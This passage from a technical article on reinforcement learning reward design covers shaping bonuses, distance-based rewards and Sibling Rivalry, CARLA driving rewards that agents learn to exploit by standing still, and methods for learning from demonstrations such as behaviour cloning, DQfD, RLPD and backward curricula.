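
At p = 0.5 the new term adds 0.05 · (1 + 2p + 3p² + … + 20p¹⁹) to the slope, which is almost exactly 0.2. This changes the slope from −0.1 to +0.1, so gradient ascent from a random policy now leads to the goal. Always going right is still the best policy, with a return of 2.

The local optimum at p = 0 remains. When an agent that nearly always turns left tries the other direction, it usually gains a single bonus of 0.05 but loses the prize of 0.1, so the slope at that end is −0.05. But far fewer starting policies now lead to this optimum, because the bottom of the valley has moved from p = 0.757 to about 0.29. A bonus above 0.1 per step would remove the local optimum.

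The invariance theorem does not cover this bonus, so adding it can change which policy is best. This would happen if the map had a second corridor that also ran to the right from the start but ended at a blank wall after 50 cells. Walking to the wall would earn 50 bonuses, or 2.5 in total, while reaching the goal would earn 2, so the best policy under the new reward would be to walk into the dead end.

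Reducing the bonus b below about 0.033 would fix this, because the goal is then worth more (1 + 20b > 50b). But if b is below 0.025, the slope at p = 0.5 in the original corridor points left again. The designer therefore has to choose b between about 0.025 and 0.033, which requires knowing the lengths of both corridors.

### Rewarding distance to the goal

Designers seldom have such a map, so they often use distance instead. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a reward for reaching a goal state is extremely sparse, so designers commonly replace it with minus the distance to the goal. The distance can be spatial or temporal (the number of steps left). Spatial distance is easier to measure but doesn't account for walls.

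Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied what goes wrong. In their tasks an episode succeeds if the agent ends within a distance δ of the goal g. The agent receives one reward, which depends on its final state s:

- 1 if d(s,g) ≤ δ
- −d(s,g) otherwise

Only a state at the goal earns the maximum, so the best outcome is the same as under the sparse reward. With γ = 1, this is nearly the same as potential-based shaping with the potential −d, except that the agent keeps the potential of its final state. The problem is how the reward ranks failures.

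The first example is a circular track bent so that one point lies close to the goal in a straight line but far from it along the track. An agent trained on the distance reward settles at that point, because moving along the track in either direction first increases its straight-line distance to the goal.

Walls can also create local optima when the reward is based on distance to the goal. In a 10 × 10 maze, the agent observed its own coordinates and those of the goal, but not the walls. An agent trained with PPO on this reward always ended up in a corridor at the top of the maze and never reached the goal. In a second, U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk from one end to the other but got stuck behind the dividing wall.

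A distance reward can also trap an agent even when it never needs to move away from its goal. Trott and colleagues gave an agent a blank 13 × 13 grid and a target picture. The agent could move around and switch pixels on or off, and the distance was the number of wrong pixels. Every correct switch reduced the distance, so the agent could reach the goal directly. But an untrained agent switches pixels more or less at random. If the target has, say, 20 lit pixels out of 169, a random switch on a blank grid is wrong 88% of the time. Wrong switches increase the distance, so the agent soon learned never to switch a pixel.

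This is the same trap as in the corridor, because switching a pixel helps only if the agent has already learned which one to switch. A similar agent that had to build structures in Minecraft stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

### Sibling Rivalry

On the bent track, a designer can see where the agent gets stuck and reward it for ending far from that point. Trott and colleagues call such a point an *anti-goal*, written ḡ, and change the reward for a failed episode to

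min[0, −d(s,g) + d(s,ḡ)]

The agent earns reward by approaching the goal and by keeping away from the anti-goal. Capping this reward at zero ensures that no failure earns as much as a success. When the anti-goal was placed by hand, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal on the track. In most tasks, though, nobody knows in advance where the local optimum is, and a fixed anti-goal can create a new one.

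Their method, Sibling Rivalry, finds the anti-goal from the agent's own behaviour. If the agent is settling into a trap, most of its episodes end there. Each round of training therefore works as follows:

1. Draw a starting state and a goal, and run the current policy twice. The two runs are siblings.
2. Recalculate both rewards with the formula above, using the final state of each run as the anti-goal for the other.
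3. Find out which run ended closer to the goal. Always keep the other one, which ended farther away. Keep the closer one only if it reached the goal or if the two ended within a distance ε of each other.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary on-policy method such as PPO.

Suppose a trap lies 2 units from the goal. If both siblings end in it, they are zero units apart and each earns −2. If one instead ends 4 units from the goal and 3 from its sibling in the trap, it earns −4 + 3 = −1, which is better than −2. The plain distance reward would have given it −4. For straight-line distances, the triangle inequality guarantees that a sibling that ends elsewhere while the other is in the trap never earns less than it would have in the trap.

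However, the sibling run that stayed in the trap gets an even higher reward, −2 + 3 = 1, which the cap reduces to zero. Training on both runs would reinforce the trapped run more strongly, so step 3 leaves it out.

The extra reward also fades without needing a schedule. Once one sibling reaches the goal, its final state is almost the same as g, so the two distances in the other sibling's reward nearly cancel and a failure earns about zero. This leaves the original sparse reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

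Trott and colleagues compared their method with two that learn from the sparse reward alone. A *curiosity* method gives the agent a bonus for reaching states that a separate network predicts badly. *Hindsight experience replay* relabels a failed episode as if the state it reached had been the goal, so every episode contains an example of reaching some goal. For the mazes, the table shows how many of five runs found the goal.

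| Method | Point maze | Robot in U-shaped maze | Pixel picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, distance reward | 0 | 0 | no progress |
| PPO, Sibling Rivalry | 5 | 5 | learned |
| PPO, curiosity | 1 | 2 | failed |
| Hindsight replay | 1 | 3, with low success rates | learned quickly |

Hindsight replay did well on the picture task because the agent learns from relabelling how switches relate to targets. In the mazes, the agent learned little about goals on the far side from the states it reached near the start. In the robot task, this was partly because all the goals lay at the far end of the U. Trott and colleagues acknowledge that the problem becomes considerably easier when the goals are spread over the whole maze. They chose the harder version because they did not want to assume that a task will include easy goals along the way.

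The threshold ε in step 3 has to be chosen carefully. Experiments in the 10 × 10 maze covered every whole number from 0 to 10. With a low threshold, the learner discarded most of the closer runs, explored widely and made slow progress towards the goal. With a high threshold, it kept nearly all of them and got stuck in the top corridor, as it had with the plain distance reward. Values in between worked, and the main experiment used 5. In U-shaped mazes with longer arms, the range of good values shrank because almost every position in the maze was further from the goal than the trap. In a straight corridor, where distance is a good guide, every value tested succeeded.

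The pixel task never excluded either sibling, and the changed reward was enough to keep the agent switching pixels. With the same reward in Minecraft, the agent learned to complete many of the target structures exactly, but that experiment included no other methods for comparison.

These results date from 2019, and the rival methods are from 2017. *SIBRE* (2020) combined Sibling Rivalry with a second shaping method, which sped up learning in the maze, and noted that Sibling Rivalry works only with on-policy algorithms. Sibling Rivalry's reward also changes whenever the policy does. According to Bahrpeyma, it is still an open question how quickly a reward can adapt before it destabilises the learner.

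*Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) tries to replace the misleading distance with one learned from recorded behaviour, based on which states the recorded policy goes on to visit. Under the paper's assumptions, this learned distance shrinks as the shortest path to the goal gets shorter, and it always ranks an action on the shortest path above one that is not. A reward based on it would not lead an agent into a wall, but it depends on recordings that cover the route.

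### A driving reward with many terms

Engineers who train driving agents face a harder version of the dead-end corridor, with a weight to choose for every aspect of good driving. Most of this work uses CARLA, a simulator of urban traffic. One widely used reward comes from Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, who trained an agent called Roach with PPO. Roach sees a map-like view from above with the true positions of all road users. At each step its reward is the sum of these terms:

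| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1 − (difference from the desired speed) / (6 m/s) |
| Position | −0.5 per metre from the centre line of the planned route |
| Heading | −1 per radian of deviation from the direction of the route |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering changes by more than 0.01 |
| Ending | at least −1 for a crash, a traffic violation, leaving the route or standing still too long |

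The desired speed is 6 m/s on a clear road and falls to zero as the car approaches an obstacle or a red light. Hand-written rules detect the obstacles. Zhang and colleagues report that this reward term helped training substantially, but also that Roach learned the detector's errors. On motorways it slowed for cars in neighbouring lanes because the detector counted them as obstacles. It tended to crash after right turns, where the detection area did not cover vehicles and pedestrians on the right.

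*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents trained on this reward sometimes stopped at green lights and waited. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward of 1 at every step, ten times a second. Driving on at the desired speed earns no more and risks a collision. Lights in CARLA are red for long periods and green for short ones, so a car that waits through the green phase soon earns the full reward again. The behavior eventually disappeared in many training runs, but even a fully trained agent slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up once it had passed.

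Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a single source of reward, the percentage of the route that the car completes in each step:

reward = (route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T

Each penalty factor lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 as long as the car obeys the corresponding rule. Driving 4 km/h over the speed limit halves the reward for that step, and driving 8 km/h over reduces it to zero. Other factors penalise leaving the lane, straying from its centre, coming within a second of a collision, and uncomfortable acceleration or turning. Serious failures end the episode, so the car loses any remaining reward. These include collisions, running a red light or a stop sign, leaving the road, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is an additional penalty of 1 for a collision or running a red light.

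The reward has about as many rules as Roach's, but the penalties multiply the progress instead of adding to it. A parked car makes no progress, so it earns nothing no matter how well it keeps to its lane. The total for a route is 100, so the car cannot earn more by waiting or going in circles.

This reward is simple but not sparse. As with the plain bonus in the corridor, the car earns something for every metre and keeps it even if it crashes later. Standing still also remains a weak local optimum. On a training route of 1 km, a penalty of 1 cancels the reward for 10 metres of progress, so a car that crashes within the first 10 metres ends up with less than a car that never moved. Jaeger and colleagues warn that T has to be small for this reason.

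### The effect of the mini-batch size

PPO estimates the slope of the return from a *mini-batch*, a group of recorded steps that it averages over before each update. Larger mini-batches let engineers spread the work over many simulators and so train on much more data. Jaeger and colleagues trained agents with both rewards and two mini-batch sizes, and tested them on 36 routes of 1 to 2 km with dangerous situations, such as other cars running red lights. The *driving score* is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction. The table gives the mean of five training runs and the standard deviation between them.

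| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, sum of terms | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the standard mini-batch of 256, the detailed hints in the Roach reward added 13 points. With a mini-batch of 1,024, the agents trained on that reward nearly stopped driving. On many routes they stood still, which avoided all penalties for position and heading and lost them only the speed reward. The route-completion agents improved by 17 points with the larger mini-batch and varied less from run to run. Jaeger and colleagues had already raised the Roach reward's score from 22 to 34 by choosing better training settings, so the comparison does not rely on a weak baseline.

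They suggest that larger mini-batches smooth the gradient, which makes the learner more likely to settle in a local optimum. This fits the corridor example, where a more accurate estimate of the slope leads the agent into the trap more reliably. They offer the smoothing explanation only as a hypothesis, and their experiment does not rule out another. Each update with the larger mini-batch uses four times as much driving data, so the learner makes a quarter as many updates from the same total. At the end of training, the agents with the Roach reward had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer, so they may have been trapped or just learning slowly. Either way, the route-completion agents coped with the same reduction in updates.

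### Dense hints when data are plentiful

Jaeger and colleagues then trained their agent, CaRL, on 300 million steps with a mini-batch of 16,384, which took a week on one machine with eight graphics processors. The driving score rose to 64, from 31 for the same design trained on 10 million steps with a mini-batch of 1,024. Roach, trained with its original settings, scored 22, and a planner that imitates a rule-based expert scored 62. The rule-based expert scored highest, at 73, partly because it receives information about each dangerous situation that no real perception system would provide.

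The 42-point gap between CaRL and Roach reflects more than the difference in reward, because CaRL also had 30 times as much data, different training settings and a wider view of the road. The wider view made the task harder to learn at first and lowered the score from 41 to 31 in the small runs, but it let the car see fast traffic in time to react. The comparison lacks an agent trained on the Roach reward for 300 million steps. Small mini-batches might have kept such an agent out of the local optimum, but they would have made training much harder to spread over many machines.

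The evidence indicates that detailed hints help most when the agent has too little experience to work out good driving for itself. Any errors in the hints remain in the objective throughout training, and an agent with enough data will learn to exploit them. The route-completion reward gives less guidance early on, but its optimum is close to what the designers want.

In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on scale with a camera-based driving policy. They first trained it to imitate an expert, then improved it with PPO and the route-completion reward. Imitation alone gave a driving score of 18 on the same routes.

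| Steps of reinforcement learning | Mini-batch | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 18.4 |
| 10 million | 256 | 12.7 |
| 40 million | 1,024 | 25.3 |
| 100 million | 4,096 | 39.9 |

With 10 million steps, training failed to converge and the driver performed worse than before. Shi and colleagues increased the amount of data and the mini-batch size together, so their results do not isolate the effect of either change.

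An added term can also be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. Jaeger and colleagues tested their agent in nuPlan, a second simulator, which replays 15-second scenes from real traffic and scores agents on a weighted sum of progress, safety distance, comfort and speed-limit compliance. They added these terms to their reward in the same proportions and doubled the training data to a billion steps. The agent's score rose from about 91 to between 93 and 94, and it outscored the best rule-based planner.

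In early experiments in CARLA, the same kind of reward made driving worse, because a stationary car scores perfectly on comfort, safety distance and speed-limit compliance. The same local optimum exists in nuPlan, but episodes there begin with the car moving at the human driver's speed, so the agent experiences driving from the first step. A car that stops may also be hit by the replayed traffic. As in the corridor with many starting points, where episodes begin determines whether a local optimum harms learning.

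*MILER* (2026), which builds on CaRL's training code, deals with the same problem by changing the reward over time. Penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving start mild and reach full strength after the first 2% of training. This gives the agent time to learn to drive before standing still looks like the safest policy.

Engineers can follow this advice only if they can collect enough data. At ten steps a second, 300 million steps take about 347 days of continuous driving, and even the small runs of 10 million steps take more than 11 days. A simulator can produce this much data in a week, but a team with one physical robot cannot, so imperfect hints may still be the better choice for that team. The learning algorithm also matters. PPO adds up rewards over long stretches of driving, while methods such as SAC learn from one step at a time. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that SAC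 and similar methods would have more difficulty with so few hints, but they did not test this.

More data also cannot supply what the reward leaves out. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained agents for 100 billion steps in traffic with copies of themselves. One reward covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, while the other added terms for comfort and lane-keeping. Agents trained with the shorter reward almost never caused collisions among their own copies. Among cars that followed a standard rule-based traffic model, they caused at least ten times as many, and further training did not steadily reduce the number. Agents trained with the longer reward showed the same pattern, with an even wider gap.

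The short reward also produced rough driving. On nuPlan's comfort measure, an agent trained with it scored 39 out of 100, against 95 for a rule-based planner. CaRL, whose reward includes a factor for comfort, scored 89 on the same test.

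## Learning from demonstrations

The designers in the previous section had to write a formula for good driving or for progress through a maze, but doing the task is often easier than writing the formula. A recorded demonstration gives the learner the states an expert passed through and the actions the expert took in them. In the corridor, one recording shows the learner 20 steps to the right, a sequence that a random agent would find about once in a million episodes.

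A learner can copy a recorded demonstration, replay it, start episodes from its states, or receive a shaping bonus for acting as the expert did. These four uses have different requirements for the recordings and the environment.

### Behaviour cloning

*Behaviour cloning* trains the policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. A common loss is

L = −Σ log π(a|s)

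where the sum runs over all recorded pairs of state and action. The loss is small when the policy gives each recorded action a high probability. It contains no reward, so it makes no difference how sparse the reward is.

In the corridor, every recorded step adds −log p to the loss, so training raises p, the probability of going right. Training only has to raise p above 0.757, the bottom of the valley in the return, because gradient ascent on the task reward can then keep raising it. Even a poor clone with p = 0.8, which makes a mistake at one step in five and reaches the goal in only about 1% of episodes, is a good enough starting point.

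A clone that gets no further training can be fragile. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a single mistake may take the clone to a state that the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy and is likely to make more mistakes. If the clone errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then the clone's expected cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

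*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. If the clone errs with probability ε at each step, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case it never recovers and loses all T − t + 1 steps from there to the end of the episode. Summing over t gives an expected loss below T²ε. With one mistake per 1,000 steps, the clone in this worst case loses on average 0.2 steps in an episode of 20 and 19 steps in an episode of 200, about 90 times as many.

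Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often too pessimistic. They ask how the loss depends on the number of recorded episodes, n, rather than on a given error rate. Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, and that one of the |Π| candidate policies matches the expert exactly. Cloning with the logarithmic loss above then falls short of the expert by at most a constant times

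R · log|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible total reward. The length of the episode matters only through R. In the corridor R is 1 however long the corridor is, and in a task with a reward at every step the shortfall grows linearly with T instead of quadratically. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with total reward scaled to the same range, longer episodes did not make the clones worse.

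The quadratic growth can return if the policy has separate parameters for each step or if the expert's actions vary at random. Human experts' actions do vary, and they may react to things that the learner can't observe. Ross and colleagues' remedy was to have the expert label the states that the learner reaches, so the expert must be available during training.

Further training doesn't always improve a clone. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) recorded 100 demonstrations in which people used virtual reality to control a simulated robot arm and stack blocks. The clone built a stack of two blocks in 65% of attempts and a stack of three in 1%. An actor-critic learner that started from this clone did no better. Its critic was untrained, so the first updates changed the actor arbitrarily and erased what the actor had learned.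 Training the critic on stored data beforehand did not help.

Shi and colleagues' driving policy from the previous section outperformed its clone only in the longer training runs. The corridor calculation assumes exact slopes, but a real learner has to estimate them and can lose a good starting policy before its estimates become accurate.

A clone may also fail when the task changes slightly. In *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Asayesh, Darani and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 demonstrations of a robot arm inserting an object into a slot in a stationary disk. The clone succeeded in 60% of attempts when the disk was still and 10% when it rotated. DSRL, a method that keeps the clone fixed and learns only which noise to feed it, reached 60% and 20%. The best method in the comparison, which could depart from the clone's behaviour, reached 100% and 90%.

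### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

An off-policy learner can train on the expert's transitions as if they were its own, if they include rewards. Suppose a Q-learner in the corridor has one successful walk in its replay buffer and moves its estimates fully to each new target. The final transition raises the estimate for "right" in the last cell to 1. Replaying the transition before it then raises the estimate one cell earlier, and so on. After at most 20 passes through the recording, the estimate at the start is 1 for going right and 0.1 for turning left. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, so this works even if the agent can't yet repeat the walk.

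A neural network also estimates the value of actions that don't appear in the demonstrations, and these estimates may be far too high. If it outputs 3 for an unrecorded left turn halfway along the corridor, the learner passes that 3 back to earlier cells as if it were a real reward.

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, deal with this by adding an imitation loss on the recorded transitions. Their method is known as DQfD, and the loss is

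max over a of [Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)] − Q(s,a_E)

Here a_E is the expert's action, and l is a margin that equals 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. The loss is zero only when the estimate for the expert's action is at least 0.8 above every other estimate. At the start of the corridor, estimates of 0.1 for left and 0 for right give a loss of 0.9. The optimal values, 0.1 and 1, give a loss of zero.

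DQfD adds this loss to the usual Q-learning error, the same error computed over ten steps, and a small penalty on large network weights. The learner first makes 750,000 updates on the recordings alone. It then starts to play but keeps the recordings in its buffer permanently.

Hester and colleagues tested Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD) on 42 Atari games. A person played each game three to twelve times, which produced 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher in 41 of the games than a similar learner without demonstrations, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD outscored the best human demonstration in 14 games, while pure imitation scored lower than the demonstrator in every game.

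The margin continues to favour the expert's action even after the learner has found a better one. Nair and colleagues avoid this with a *Q-filter*, which copies the expert only where the critic rates the expert's action above the actor's own. The actor's additional loss is

L_BC = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² · 1[Q(sᵢ,aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ,π(sᵢ))]

The last factor is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so the actor stops copying the expert in each state where its own action has become better. This depends on the critic correctly judging which action is better. Each update uses 1,024 of the agent's own transitions and 128 from the demonstrations, and the agent also uses hindsight experience replay.

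The table shows success rates for stacking blocks, using the same 100 demonstrations or subsets of them. The agent received a reward either only when all blocks were in place or for each block in place. In the last column, some episodes started from recorded states, a technique described in the next subsection.

| Blocks | Reward | No demonstrations | Cloning, then RL | Buffer and Q-filter | Same, with recorded starts |
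|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All in place | 0% | 65% | 99% | 97% |
| 3 | All in place | 0% | 1% | 99% | 89% |
| 4 | All in place | – | – | 1% | 54% |
| 4 | Each block | 0% | 0% | 91% | 73% |
| 5 | Each block | – | – | 49% | 50% |
| 6 | Each block | – | – | 4% | 32% |

The gain over cloning is very large, but the figures for taller stacks are uncertain because Nair and colleagues could run each method only twice with four and five blocks, and once with six. The filter sped up learning with three blocks and had mixed effects on the longer tasks.

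*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith et al., 2023) drops the imitation loss. Its method, RLPD, draws half of every training batch from the agent's own experience and half from earlier data, which may be expert recordings or mediocre attempts. The fixed share keeps the earlier data from becoming a tiny fraction of each batch as the agent gathers experience. If 5,000 recorded transitions shared a buffer with a million others, a batch of 256 sampled uniformly would contain about one of them, compared with 128 under RLPD.

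RLPD limits the inflated estimates for unrecorded actions with *layer normalisation*, which rescales values inside the critic's network. This prevents the estimate for any action from exceeding ‖w‖, the overall size of the weights in the network's final layer. RLPD also averages over ten critics when it updates the actor and makes many updates per environment step.

In three simulated tasks for a robotic hand, RLPD beat earlier methods even when Ball and colleagues gave it only 22 human recordings. Without layer normalisation, it made no progress on any of the three. With the full data set of 500 recordings, its result in the door-opening task was 2.5 times the previous best.

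Robot researchers still build on this approach. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses RLPD's equal split on physical robots with sparse rewards. *Learning Loco-Manipulation From SMPC Demonstrations With Sparse Offline-to-Online RL* (2026) initially fills half of the buffer with expert data, then phases that data out once the agent succeeds often enough. Its expert is a program that tries many action sequences in simulation and keeps the best. The method also limits the critic's outputs to the range of possible returns, which is known because the reward is simple.

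Asayesh and colleagues compared RLPD with cloning and with IBRL. IBRL trains a separate clone, which proposes actions while the agent explores and when the critic computes its targets. The table gives the final success rates in simulation, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | RLPD | IBRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 3 | 70% | 95% | 96% |
| Closing a box | 3 | 38% | 94% | 94% |
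| Pulling with a stick | 3 | 25% | 18% | 72% |
| Moving a can | 20 | 70% | 71% | 91% |
| Fitting a square nut | 100 | 60% | 79% | 91% |
| Sorting shapes | 100 | 10% | 0% | 78% |
| Hanging a tool | 150 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

RLPD learned two of the tasks almost perfectly from three demonstrations. It never learned to hang a tool, a task that takes up to 600 steps and requires a precise insertion. The behavior-cloned policy succeeded at that task half the time. IBRL reached a 50% success rate on it after 470,000 steps but ended at zero. According to Asayesh and colleagues, mixing demonstrations into the replay data becomes less effective as tasks get longer.

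### Starting episodes from recorded states

Varying the starting position removed the valley in the corridor's return. In most tasks nobody could list the useful starting positions, but engineers can take them from a recorded demonstration. This works wherever they can set the environment to a chosen state, usually in a simulator.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, start near the end of a recording and work backwards:

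1. Record one successful run.
2. Start episodes from states shortly before its end, and train the agent with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO.
3. When at least 20% of the episodes score as well as the recording did from the same point, move the start slightly earlier.
4. Continue until the episodes begin where the task begins.

This works because each new starting cell adds only one choice to learn. If every cell of the corridor has its own probability of going right, initially 0.5, an agent that starts in the last cell, one step from the goal, succeeds in half of its episodes and soon learns to go right there. When it starts one cell earlier, it needs one new correct choice followed by one it already knows, so about half of its episodes succeed again. The same holds for every earlier cell, so about 20 easy problems replace the one-in-a-million search.

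If ten episodes are enough for each cell, training takes 200 episodes and at most 2,100 steps. For a corridor of N cells, the number of steps grows as N² rather than 2ᴺ. Salimans and Chen found this quadratic growth in experiments on a cliff walk with the same structure.

Working backwards also removes the attraction of the consolation prize. By the time the agent starts at the first cell, going right is worth the probability that it completes the other 19 steps. If it goes right with probability 0.95 in each of those cells, this value is 0.38, well above the prize of 0.1. If the probability in each cell is below about 0.89, turning left is still better, so the start must not move back too quickly.

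Salimans and Chen applied the method to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They recorded 15 minutes of play with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500 points. The trained agent scored 74,500, compared with 41,098 for the best earlier result. The agent picked up more diamonds than they had, and it used a key that reappears after a while, which they had not known.

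The agent played about 50 billion frames on 128 graphics processors over two weeks, so Salimans and Chen could not repeat the run to see how reliable the method is. The policy was also brittle, and its average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's previous action with a probability of 25% at each frame. For Gravitar and Pitfall, Salimans and Chen found no settings that worked for the whole recording. An agent rarely reaches exactly the states in the recording, so it has to generalise from similar ones, which was harder in those two games.

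Nair and colleagues drew starting states at random from their recordings instead of working backwards. This raised the success rate from 4% to 32% with six blocks but lowered it from 99% to 89% with three. Random recorded starts bias the training data towards late stages of the task and inflate the critic's estimates, so they are worth using only if the agent would otherwise get stuck partway through. Salimans and Chen found that they needed to move the starting point backwards gradually to benefit from their recording at all.

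On a physical robot, engineers can sometimes make the task easier instead. In their disk experiment, Asayesh and colleagues increased the difficulty in stages, ending with continuous rotation. Their method completed all the stages in both runs, each taking about three hours. RLPD made little progress through the same stages, so starting with an easier task was not enough by itself.

### Demonstrations as a shaping potential

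A recording can also supply the potential Φ for potential-based shaping, which designers otherwise have to invent. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, give a state and action a high potential if the expert took the same action in a similar state. They measure the similarity between a state s and a recorded state s_d with a Gaussian function:

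g(s, s_d) = exp(−½ (s − s_d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s_d))

They scale every state variable to lie between 0 and 1 and set Σ to a constant σ times the identity matrix, so the exponent becomes −‖s − s_d‖²/(2σ). The potential Φ(s,a) is the highest similarity between s and any recorded state in which the expert chose action a, or zero if the expert never chose a. With σ = 0.2, the potential is 0.98 if the nearest such state is at distance 0.1, 0.54 at distance 0.5, and 0.08 at distance 1.

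The bonus for taking action a in state s, and then a′ in s′, is

F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

This is the usual formula with actions added, and it also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The learner can instead use Φ as its initial action values, or do both. In the corridor, one recording gives "right" an initial value of 1 in every cell and "left" 0. A Q-learner with these values goes right from the first episode, apart from occasional random moves.

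Brys and colleagues tested the method on Cart Pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The demonstrator was another trained agent that made 5% of its moves at random. With a recording of 128 steps, the shaped learner improved much faster than one without demonstrations. They then varied the recording from a single step to 4,096 steps. Shaping produced nearly optimal policies from recordings orders of magnitude shorter than cloning needed, because two well-chosen samples are enough to convey a good policy for this task. Cloning did better with the longest recordings because a clone averages out the demonstrator's random moves, while the potential treats every recorded action as equally good.

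Brys and colleagues gave each learner a recording of a single playthrough of a version of Super Mario. The recordings came from four demonstrators: a weak trained agent (962 points on average), a simple hand-written program (1,250), a person (1,924) and a nearly optimal agent (2,619). They averaged the results over 100 trials for each demonstrator. Shaping matched or beat the other methods with all four. Cloning did worst with the human recordings, which were inconsistent. Shaping needed some tuning, though. Setting the initial values and adding the bonus worked best in Cart Pole, while setting only the initial values worked better in Mario.

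Conflicting recordings can produce conflicting bonuses, so *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2016) summarises the recordings first. It uses *inverse reinforcement learning* to find a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, here a weighted sum of features of the state, and uses that function as the potential. In a maze, the learner started worse than one without demonstrations, with a total reward of −7,973 against −3,730 in the first episode. But over the whole of training it accumulated −93,592 against −151,526, and it also did significantly better than the similarity method. In three simpler tasks, *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2015) had found that the Gaussian potential captured local detail and sped up learning, while the inferred reward coped better with bad demonstrations.

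Asayesh and colleagues' 2026 method, TIGER, applies a similar idea to robots that learn from camera images. Every few steps, a clone predicts the next several actions, and TIGER converts them into a target position and orientation for the robot's hand. A score m measures how closely the hand matches the target, from near 0 to exactly 1:

m = exp(−λ_p · distance) · exp(−λ_q · angle)

The constants λ_p and λ_q set how quickly the score falls. At each step the agent receives the task reward plus the weighted change in m. While the target stays the same, these changes add up to the final score minus the initial one, as with a potential. When a new target replaces the old one, the terms no longer cancel, so the invariance theorem doesn't apply. Asayesh and colleagues instead set the weights so that a failed episode can earn at most about two-thirds of the reward for success. This precaution is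 similar to choosing a small enough bonus in the corridor with a dead end.

Adding this reward to RLPD raised the success rate in the stick-pulling task from 18% to 92% and in shape sorting from 0% to 77%. Adding it to IBRL raised the rate for hanging a tool from 0% to 79%. The reward made little difference to assembly and box closing, which both learners had almost mastered without it. The clone solved shape sorting only 10% of the time, but it mostly failed at the final insertion, so its earlier movements were still useful guidance. The method works less well when the hand's position is a poor measure of progress, as in tasks that depend on pressing with the right force.

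### Local optima that demonstrations do not remove

An agent can have successful demonstrations in its buffer and still learn to stop before finishing the task. Nair and colleagues saw this when they removed the imitation loss in the four-block task with a reward for each block. The agent added one block to the stack and then stopped. Placing another could have earned more, but an unskilled agent risked knocking over a block already in place, so stopping was safer. The demonstrations showed that higher rewards existed but did not make the agent skilful enough to get them. With the imitation loss, the agent kept practising the later steps and reached a 91% success rate.

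A clone can also lack an action that it needs. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) construct tasks in which the expert sometimes takes an essential action that the recordings happen to miss. A clone that matches the recorded frequencies gives this action zero probability. With fewer than 1/(20ε) recordings (50 for ε = 0.001), at least half the time no policy restricted to the clone's actions comes within ε of the expert's return. Further training on the clone's own episodes can't fix this, because the agent never tries the missing action. A neural network rarely outputs a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability has almost the same effect on learning.

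Making the clone act at random some of the time would restore the action, but at a high price. If a perfect clone in the corridor replaces 10% of its actions with random ones, it reaches the goal in only 36% of episodes. Wagenmaker and colleagues add randomness mainly where the recordings say little. In a task with a finite table of states and A actions, they mix the ordinary clone with a policy that gives each action the probability

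(n(s,a) + 1) / (n(s) + A)

where n counts how often the recordings contain the state or the pair. With four actions, an action that the expert never took gets a probability of 1 in 6 if the state appears twice in the recordings and 1 in 54 if it appears 50 times. For robots, they train several predictors on resampled versions of the recordings and add more noise where the predictors disagree. In simulation and on a physical arm, reinforcement learning improved these clones more than ordinary ones, and they performed just as well before the extra training.

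Demonstrations help little if the best behaviour is far from anything the expert did. Suppose that turning left at the start of the corridor now leads into a second corridor, where 19 more correct moves earn a reward of 5, instead of giving a reward of 0.1. All the recordings go right, so an agent that has learned from them gets 1 in every episode. If it turns left, it still moves at random in the second corridor, so it can expect about 0.00001. The recorded route has become a local optimum, and copying it, replaying it, starting from states along it and using it as a potential all lead the agent to that optimum.

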